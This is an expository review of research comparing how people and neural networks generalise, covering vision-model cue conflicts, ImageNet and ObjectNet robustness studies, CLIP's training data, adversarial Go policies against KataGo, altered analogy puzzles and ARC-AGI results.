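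In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models on seven cue conflicts besides shape versus texture, and collected ten human answers for each image. In one conflict, they combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. In another, they printed the name of one object across a picture of a different one. People named the pictured object 67.5% of the time, while Qwen3.5 models ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. But every model shared some human preferences, such as choosing the object in front over the one behind.

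The models therefore have no common way of seeing. The human figures also vary. Gavrikov and colleagues note that people typically prefer coarse structure when they see a small picture or view it from far away.

Gavrikov and colleagues also tried to change the models' preferences. When the prompt asked about the printed word, four models named it at least 98% of the time. Prompts that asked for coarse structure or fine detail shifted the same models' choices by at most 15 percentage points, and worked examples in the prompt almost never helped. Several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the signals that the image-processing part passes to the language part. When the researchers trained a few extra inputs to the image-processing part and left the model unchanged, they could steer the choice between coarse structure and fine detail, or between front and back, 87%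 to 99% of the time. So a model's preference for a cue depends partly on which information its image-processing part passes on.

A model that resembles people on one cue may not resemble them on another. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how far vision-language models rely on the surrounding scene by erasing an object, leaving the things that usually accompany it, and asking whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. They measured reliance on printed text in a similar way. Across 18 models, the two kinds of reliance correlated at −0.34, which could be chance, but each measure was useful within its own domain. In nine models not used to design the measure, reliance on a pasted word closely predicted which ones a handwritten sticker on a real object would mislead (rank correlation 0.93).

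### Learning a new category from a few examples

All of these experiments use categories the model already knows. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested the extension claim more directly, with new categories. They photographed simple toy objects, so the pictures could not have been in any training set. In one task, a model saw a green cube labelled "dax" and a yellow sphere labelled "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. Naming it by shape gives "dax" and naming it by colour gives "fep", and the examples fit both rules equally well. This is a small version of Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, with familiar properties.

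Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o all leaned moderately towards shape on average. Allen and colleagues cite studies in which people also lean towards shape, from early childhood. They did not test people on the objects they used to test the models, so their results do not show whether people's preference is equally strong.

The preference also varied with how the examples were presented. In both tasks with made-up words, all three models relied more on shape when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, Claude relied more on shape when it read descriptions. The models also tended to favour whichever property came first in a written description, so they were less likely to go by shape after reading "an object that has color red and shape cube" than when shape was listed first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first property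 as more relevant, as a human listener might. If so, this order effect would not be clear evidence that the models generalise differently from humans.

### Training on human similarity judgements

Experimenters can also train a network on people's judgements and see whether it then generalises better. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), the task is to pick the odd one out of three pictures. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), the pictures show a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

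An existing collection held 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, but covered only 1,854 pictures, too few to retrain a large model safely. The Google DeepMind team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They added a small adjustable layer to a large vision model, leaving the model itself unchanged, and trained the layer to reproduce the human choices. This "teacher" agreed with people 61.7% of the time, when the most that people's own disagreements allow is about 66.7%.
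2. The teacher judged ten million new sets of three, drawn from ImageNet photographs.
3. They trained other vision models to match the teacher's judgements, including how uncertain it was.

The trained models became much more like people on new similarity judgements. The improvement was largest for broad distinctions, such as which of three very different things is least like the others. Before training, the models picked the majority's answer 36% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. After training, they picked it 66% to 69% of the time. People agreed with one another 62% of the time, but a majority answer is easier to match than an individual's. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to answer also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

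Given a single labelled example of each class, the models also recognised pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. Accuracy rose on all four tests where the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of the same class. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong. The teacher's human-like judgements probably contributed to these gains, but the models may also have benefited from whatever else the teacher had learned from its much larger training set.

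Anand and Krithivasan (2026), in *Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks*, trained networks on people's confusions. People had seen a picture very briefly and then chosen which of two others showed the same kind of object. From 48,689 of these choices, the researchers estimated how often people confused each of 52 classes with each other class. They then trained ResNets, already trained on ImageNet, to minimise

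0.8 × the usual loss + 0.2 × the mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and people's.

For instance, if people had mistaken bears for dogs 5% of the time, the second term would push the network to give "dog" a 5% probability for every picture of a bear.

Accuracy on clean pictures was 100% with or without the human data. At the highest noise levels tested, the human data raised accuracy from 47% to 66% with Gaussian noise and from 44% to 67% with salt-and-pepper noise. The gain was only 4 percentage points with blur and 2 with image compression. Label smoothing, a common training technique that spreads some probability evenly over the wrong classes, made the network worse under noise. This suggests that softer labels alone do not explain the gain, although the comparison also changed the form of the loss. A better control would keep the loss the same and shuffle the human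 confusions among the classes.

Training on noise helped far more than the human data did. A network trained for longer on salt-and-pepper noise, without data on human confusions, reached 96% accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise, and adding the human data raised this to 100%. In the 2018 experiments, training on one kind of noise had not carried over to another, but the networks here had been pretrained on ImageNet, and their pictures were easy enough that they classified all of them correctly without noise.

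Both methods reduced errors, but their accuracy gains do not show that the remaining errors became more like people's. Blurring the pictures given to OpenCLIP showed that accuracy and the human likeness of errors don't always improve together. Muttenthaler and colleagues' models did judge similarity more as people do, but that is a different task from naming an object. Anand and Krithivasan's networks had little chance to learn which pictures people find hard, because every picture of a bear came with the same human probabilities. Testing whether either method makes errors more human would require measuring the models' error consistency with people before and after training, on pictures that both sometimes get wrong.

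## New photographs, larger training sets and what each learner has seen

Few people ever have to recognise a cat with elephant skin or a teapot through heavy random noise. A network that fails on such pictures might still handle ordinary photographs well, so several groups tested networks on new, unaltered photographs.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Online workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected the ones that showed a particular object, such as a goldfish. Recht and colleagues chose 10,000 new pictures whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each picture) matched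 those of the original test set, and removed any with wrong labels.

The networks were roughly 10 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for about one point of this. Another suspect was the long use of the original test set. Researchers had compared networks on the same pictures for almost ten years, and might have tuned the networks to them. If so, improvements on the old set should have brought smaller improvements on the new one. They brought slightly larger ones. With both accuracies in per cent, the results closely follow the line

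new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. The choice of pictures strongly affects accuracy. When the researchers instead used the candidates with the highest selection frequencies, the networks scored 2 points higher than on the original set, although both new versions came from the same pool and had correct labels.

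*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was also slightly off. With only about ten workers judging each picture, a mediocre picture sometimes gets a high selection frequency by luck. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre pictures, so a candidate with a high selection frequency was more likely to have been lucky than an original with the same frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, even though they are still fair. When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction for this bias, about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

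Most of the drop therefore came from pictures that are also a little less obvious to people. The drop is still relevant to the comparison with people, because a person can still identify a less obvious picture correctly.

### Trained people on both test sets

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured how much accuracy people lose on the rebuilt set. Five of the researchers learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, practising on pictures from the original set and writing a guide to the difficult distinctions. Each then labelled 1,000 pictures from the original set and 1,000 from the rebuilt one, shuffled together. Many ImageNet pictures have more than one correct label, such as a desk with a laptop on it, so any label the reviewers had accepted counted as right.

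| Observer | Original set | Rebuilt set | Original, objects only | Rebuilt, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
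| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

The networks lost 5 to 8 points, and no person lost as much as one. With 1,000 pictures per set, any one person's true loss could be a point or two larger than measured, but it is unlikely to be as large as the networks'. Persons A, B and C had reviewed the labels of these pictures earlier, then avoided the pictures for six months to forget them. D and E had never seen the pictures, and their results were similar.

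The people worked slowly, taking a median of 26 seconds per picture, and could consult the guide and 100 example photographs of each class. The workers who produced the selection frequencies had only scanned a grid, so the two studies don't conflict. The new pictures also seem to have required some extra effort from the trained people, since the typical labelling time was a minute or less for 714 of them, compared with 756 of the originals. People who only glimpsed the pictures might have lost more accuracy, but this experiment didn't test that.

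People and networks also failed on different photographs. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two pictures were on both lists. This is good evidence for the error claim on unaltered photographs, but weaker evidence about features, since ImageNet networks train on 118 classes of dog and most people have never had to tell that many apart.

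### Household objects in odd positions

Most photographs on the web were taken to be shared, so they tend to show a chair upright, in a room, from the front. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph things in their own homes. An app told each worker which of four rooms to use and which of three angles to photograph from, and drew a box on the phone's screen to show how to turn the object. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

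On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152 named the right object in only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures. The gap between its best and worst accuracy was about 15 points across rooms, 20 across rotations and 15 across camera angles. Further training on ObjectNet itself raised accuracy only slowly, to 45% with 16 pictures per class and 50% with 64.

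Seven people identified the objects in the pictures with about 95% accuracy. Barbu and colleagues call this figure preliminary, and they didn't test the same people on ImageNet pictures, so we can't tell how much accuracy people lose in moving from ImageNet to these pictures.

Part of the networks' drop in accuracy came from clutter. A network trained to give one label to a picture of one object cannot determine which object on a crowded kitchen counter it should name. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 of the pictures and gave the networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Overall accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, but still far below the networks' ImageNet scores. Borji also judged many of the pictures to be hard for people.

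*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the laboratory that made ObjectNet, supplies the missing human comparison. The researchers showed people 4,771 cropped pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and had them choose among 50 kinds of object. The time people need to recognise a picture measures its difficulty independently of any network. By that measure the two collections were about equally hard, while networks find ObjectNet much harder. Cropping had removed most of the clutter, so the result mainly concerns odd positions, viewing angles and lighting, which hinder networks far more than people.

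### Effective robustness

More accurate networks usually do better on new pictures as well, which makes it hard to tell whether a training method has helped with the shift or has merely produced a better network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a quantity they call effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data).

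The function β gives the accuracy on shifted data expected of an ordinary network with a given standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the accuracies of ordinary networks. For the rebuilt ImageNet, the straight line that Recht and colleagues found is close enough to β to show how it works.

Suppose that network A scores 80% on the original set and 75% on the rebuilt one, and that network B scores 90% and 76%. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for A and 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7% for B. So

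- A has an effective robustness of 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points.
- B has an effective robustness of 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

B is still the more accurate network on the new pictures, but it has gained less there than expected from its standard accuracy. The measure can also make a poor network look better than it is, because a method that lowers both accuracies can still raise ρ.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 86 of which used methods meant to make them more robust. Success against artificial distortions was at best a weak predictor of success on new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped with several kinds of natural shift, and it did not always work. One network trained this way gained about 2 points of effective robustness, but another, trained on 300 million pictures, gained none.

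Adversarial training helped only with videos, in which a network may recognise an object in one frame and miss it in a nearly identical frame a moment later. On two tests of this, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, though they lost some accuracy. But when Recht and colleagues tried an adversarially trained network on their rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks. This is probably because adversarial training steadies a network's answers against small changes to an image. The difference between two video frames can be that small, but two separate photographs of a frog differ by more.

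### CLIP and its training data

CLIP seemed to be an exception. It learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text, and it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing each photograph with the class names. CLIP loses about 6 points on the rebuilt test set, while most ImageNet networks lose about 12. A network that scored 75% on the original set and lost 6 points would have an effective robustness of 69 − 63.05, or about 6 points, roughly three times the best gain that Taori and colleagues reported for networks with more training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also shows CLIP well above the line on the average of five natural shifts, which include ObjectNet, sketches and artistic renditions.

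The comparison is slightly unfair to the other networks. The original ImageNet test set resembles their training data, while both ImageNet test sets differ somewhat from CLIP's. Some of CLIP's effective robustness may only mean that it had not specialised in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using 16 labelled examples per class. This classifier was as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP without examples, but less robust.

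CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so the cause of its robustness was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of language in training, its use in testing, and the loss function. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of pictures, because training on a random subset of the same collection lowers a network's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the shifted one.

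To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on these pictures with the text, as CLIP is trained, and another with the usual labels. Both ended up close to the usual line, so learning from text had added little robustness. They then took a collection of 15 million varied web pictures, searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, used the matches as labels, and discarded the text. The resulting network, which contained no language model, did about as well as one trained like CLIP. They concluded that the varied pictures had made CLIP robust, and that language had helped only by making it possible to use pictures nobody had labelled.

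The first of these experiments is weaker than the second, because the best network trained on captions classified only about 32% of ImageNet images correctly, and the result might not hold for more accurate networks. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do contribute to robustness. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that language models have a special role, since a label found by searching a caption is still supervision from a caption.

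### Removing what CLIP had already seen

CLIP's robustness might have come from seeing the test pictures during training rather than from the variety of its training data. Radford and colleagues therefore searched that data for copies of test pictures. Across 35 test collections, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the copies seldom changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures appeared after CLIP's training data was collected.

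But a search for copies of test images in the training data misses images that are merely similar. The sketches in a test set may all be new to CLIP while thousands of other sketches of the same animals are in its training data. A test on sketches shows whether a network trained only on ImageNet photographs can extend "cat" from photographs to drawings, but it may only show whether CLIP can recognise another drawing of a cat.

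Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with LAION, a public collection of web pictures similar to CLIP's training set, and removed the pictures most like the test pictures until the rest were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training set is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but well overall, so its success did not depend mainly on close matches between training and test pictures.

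In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and other colleagues removed a whole style at a time, making one training set of only natural photographs and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on one style did considerably worse on the other than models trained on both. So training on drawings helps CLIP a great deal, although it can recognise a drawing of a cat without having been trained on a very similar one.

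Radford and colleagues had already found a case like this in CLIP. It classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on the raw pixels, and a search of its training data found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". It relies on training data so varied that almost nothing is new, and they call it naive to hope that this will always work.

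None of these experiments restricted people in the same way. Adults have looked at drawings since childhood, so their skill with sketches is no evidence that they could recognise a drawing of a cat after seeing only real cats.

### Unusual viewpoints and recent comparisons

Networks trained on pictures and text now do as well as people on some photographs like ObjectNet's. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, showed 25 people 600 ObjectNet pictures from ten categories for 50 or 200 milliseconds. People were right 86% of the time at 50 milliseconds and 92% at 200. At 200 milliseconds they beat every convolutional network tested, but CoCa, a relative of CLIP from 2022, matched them. CoCa had no extra training for the task, while the other networks had been trained on ImageNet pictures of the same categories.

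The test favoured the networks in one respect, because it offered only ten possible answers. When they had to name the objects freely, people did about as well as before, but the networks did worse unless they had further training. Kul and Wills had also removed pictures in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or off-centre, and they chose the categories by how difficult they were for networks, without considering how difficult they were for people. The figures therefore don't describe ObjectNet as a whole, but they show that at least some networks can now recognise objects in odd positions.

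In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, O’Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people recognise a particular object from two angles, which is harder than naming an object seen from an odd angle. They showed 200 people a computer-generated picture of an object, such as a chair, with two more pictures below it, one of the same chair from another direction and one of a different chair. People picked the right one 89% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

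O'Connell and colleagues tested the networks by comparing their internal responses to the three pictures, and counted a trial as correct if the two views of the same chair produced the more similar responses. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored 70%, and DINOv2 did best of the standard models with 73%. Networks trained on restyled ImageNet pictures, which rely on shape more than ordinary ones do, scored only 68%, so relying on outlines is evidently not the same as representing an object's shape in three dimensions.

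Ordinary training does little to prepare a network for this task, because it rewards the network for calling both chairs "chair" and so for ignoring the differences between them. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained networks on 30,565 objects, each seen from 50 directions, to link the different views of each object. On new objects from the same 13 categories, these networks came close to human performance. A design that builds a three-dimensional representation of the object came closest. The networks still had trouble with categories missing from the training set.

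People have walked around furniture and turned things over in their hands all their lives. Much of the gap closed once the networks were trained on a version of that experience, as it had when Jang and Tong trained networks on visual noise. The networks' difficulty with new categories supports the extension claim better than the original gap does. But 13 categories are a small sample of the kinds of object a person has handled, and a person who had seen only those 13 might also struggle with a new one.

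### How much a child has seen

The robustness of adults might also come from a lifetime of seeing, which amounts to a very large training set. Children have had less time to see things, so testing them helps check this explanation. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted pictures. Even the 4- to 6-year-olds coped well and did better than networks trained on ImageNet. Like adults, the children relied mainly on shape. The researchers estimated how many images a child has seen and found that children become robust with much less data than the networks that match people. They inferred that human robustness is unlikely to come merely from accumulated experience of distorted images.

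How strong that inference is depends on how one counts. A five-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had

5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600 ≈ 79 million

waking seconds. At one image per second, that is some 60 images for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. Beating a network trained on ImageNet is therefore no sign that the child learned from less.

The child has seen less than a model trained on the web. CLIP went through its 400 million pictures 32 times, which makes 12.8 billion presentations. Radford and colleagues calculate that this would take 405 years at one picture per second, or about 160 times the child's waking life. But people move their eyes about three times a second, and if each new glance counts as an image, the child has seen about 240 million images. That is more than half the number of *different* pictures that CLIP saw. The child's disadvantage therefore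 ranges from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 160, depending on how images are counted.

The variety of images is a better basis for the comparison than their number. Most of those glances fall on the same few rooms and faces, while CLIP's pictures come from all over the world and include snow leopards, oil paintings and blurred snapshots. The child has therefore seen a narrower range of things, and a four-year-old is unlikely to have practised on the artificial distortions used in such experiments. But the child's experience is richer in other ways. A child sees the same cup from hundreds of directions, in daylight and lamplight, sharp at the centre of gaze and blurred at the edges, and can pick it up to check. Networks trained to link different views of an object did far better with unusual viewpoints, so this kind of repetition may be more useful than its lack of variety suggests.

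Children also start with eyes and brains shaped by evolution, whereas a network usually starts with random numbers. The results with children are good evidence that people can become robust without anything like CLIP's collection of pictures. They don't show whether the advantage comes from how children learn, what they inherit, or seeing the same things continuously and from all sides. Training a network on video from a camera worn by a child, then testing it on the same distorted pictures, would separate the effect of this visual experience from the other two.

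### What counts as new to a person

"Out-of-distribution" has a fairly clear meaning for a network trained on ImageNet, because anyone can inspect the training set. Its meaning is doubtful for CLIP, and no record exists of a person's training data. Xu and colleagues devised a ranking of pictures by how hard people find them, and took the hard ones to be far from people's experience.

This definition works well for matching the difficulty of different distortions, but it can't show how well people handle unfamiliar pictures, because it counts whatever they recognise easily as familiar. By this definition, the rebuilt ImageNet was hardly out-of-distribution for the five people who labelled it, since their accuracy fell by less than a point. But familiar things can be hard to recognise, like a road sign in thick fog, and a bright purple cow would be easy to recognise even though it would be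 new to most people.

Another approach is to give people and networks a few examples and measure how their accuracy changes. Radford and colleagues asked people to name the breeds of cats and dogs in photographs. They were right 54% of the time without any examples and 76% of the time after seeing one example of each breed, and a second example added almost nothing. Nearly all of the improvement came on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, but across the researchers' tests its accuracy typically fell when they first gave it a few labelled examples.

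The method accounts for much of this apparent difference in how people and CLIP extend a concept from a single case. To use the examples, the researchers fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features, which discarded what CLIP had learned about the names of the breeds, whereas the people added the examples to what they already knew. Radford and colleagues suggest that a method which let CLIP do the same would narrow the gap.

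## Go, unfamiliar puzzles, simple questions and driving

In image tests, how a network generalises is hard to separate from what it can detect. Go avoids this problem because a Go program receives the exact position of every stone. The best programs also play far better than any person, so a general lack of skill can't explain a blunder that a beginner would avoid.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

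In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and a search procedure then looks ahead. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

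Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could make only legal moves. It had no access to KataGo's internal numbers or gradients, but while planning a move it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply.

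The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by exploiting a loophole. It got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules put the adversary ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a level the researchers estimate to be well above the best human players. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

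Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that most amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring of connected stones around a few of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activity was similar up to a late layer, where a few groups of units responded very differently. This suggests that the closed ring, and not just the strangeness of the games, causes the failure.

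A strong Go player on the team then learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs. These wins show that the weakness doesn't depend on a lucky sequence of moves or on one particular network.

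### Training Go programs to defend themselves

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added ring positions as starting points for a small share of the program's practice games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and tried two more defences. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, because the small filters of KataGo's convolutional network might have made it hard to treat a large ring as one group.

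| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring adversary | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring adversary with further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring adversary with further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
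| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring adversary with further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Separately trained ring adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | Separately trained ring adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring adversary with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

Defences trained on ring attacks worked well against those attacks, but new adversaries got past them. Most of the new adversaries still used a ring, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. The "gift" adversary instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

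The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round defender, but it rarely won once the defender searched more deeply. The transformer's losses show that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against itself may never encounter such odd strategies.

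This is strong evidence of a gap in what the programs learned, because the rules of Go determine what counts as a mistake, the programs are given the whole board, and the same kind of position defeats them repeatedly. It also bears on the extension claim, since the nine-round defender played 18% of its practice games against an adversary but didn't extend what it had learned to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues judge that people find all these rings about equally easy to handle, and that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. But the novice gets more help, because they already know what a ring is and hear the defence explained in words, while the program has to learn what went wrong from positions and results.

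The evidence about people is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained their ring adversary for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics chip, against versions of KataGo that could not learn from the games. Neither team ran a comparable search against a person, who would start to learn from the losses anyway. An amateur's win against the adversary shows that a strategy designed to exploit KataGo doesn't work on people, just as people can still recognise a panda in an image altered to fool a network. A fairer test would train an adversary against a program that imitates one human player, then have the adversary play that person. Gaziv and colleagues similarly used a robust network as a stand-in for human vision.

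### Familiar puzzles with changed rules

Researchers can also test generalisation by changing the rules of a familiar puzzle, which doesn't require training an opponent. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and has to say what "i j k l" changes to. Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles.

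GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training, so it might have relied on that familiarity. *Response* (2023) therefore gave people and GPT-3 the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 263 people and three models. If e and m swap places, "a b c d" changes to "a b c m", and "i j k l" should change to "i j k e". A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "i j k m".

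Lewis and Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with an invented one made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Across all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

Even in this small domain, people were less robust to new rules when the puzzles became harder. Some puzzles added a complication, such as applying the change to numbers or to a string in reverse order. With one complication, people got only 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%. People too did much worse with symbols.

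*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation for the models' errors. Using a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, which takes precise counting, and language models of that period counted badly. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people. The model may therefore have understood the analogy and failed at a step needed to apply it. This is similar to the argument that people miss some patterns in pictures because of their eyesight. But counting may not explain every error, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet.

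In a second test, Lewis and Mitchell showed people and models a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing and asked them to fill it in. In the simplest grids, each row repeats one digit. The missing cell was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Solver | Original puzzles | Missing cell moved | Symbols for digits |
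|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original puzzles but did much worse than them when the gap moved, although it could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. The original layout may suit language models because they are trained largely to continue a text from where it stops. With the gap in the middle, the model has to work backwards from later cells. This reversal is good evidence that people and these models solved the puzzles in different ways. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, so the models were not simply recalling digit grids from their training.

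All three models date from 2022 and 2023. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they did not test models trained specifically to reason, leaving those for later work. The three models' scores are therefore a poor guide to what language models can do now.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a person or a program handles unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

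Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Scores on the previous test in the series also rose, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), to 95.8% for Astra in November 2026.

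The ARC-AGI-3 scores from March showed only that the models available then failed in the setup used then, which isn't enough to conclude that such models can't learn an unfamiliar game as people do. Astra's scores differed by 30 points between two setups, so a low score can partly reflect how a model receives the game and sends its moves.

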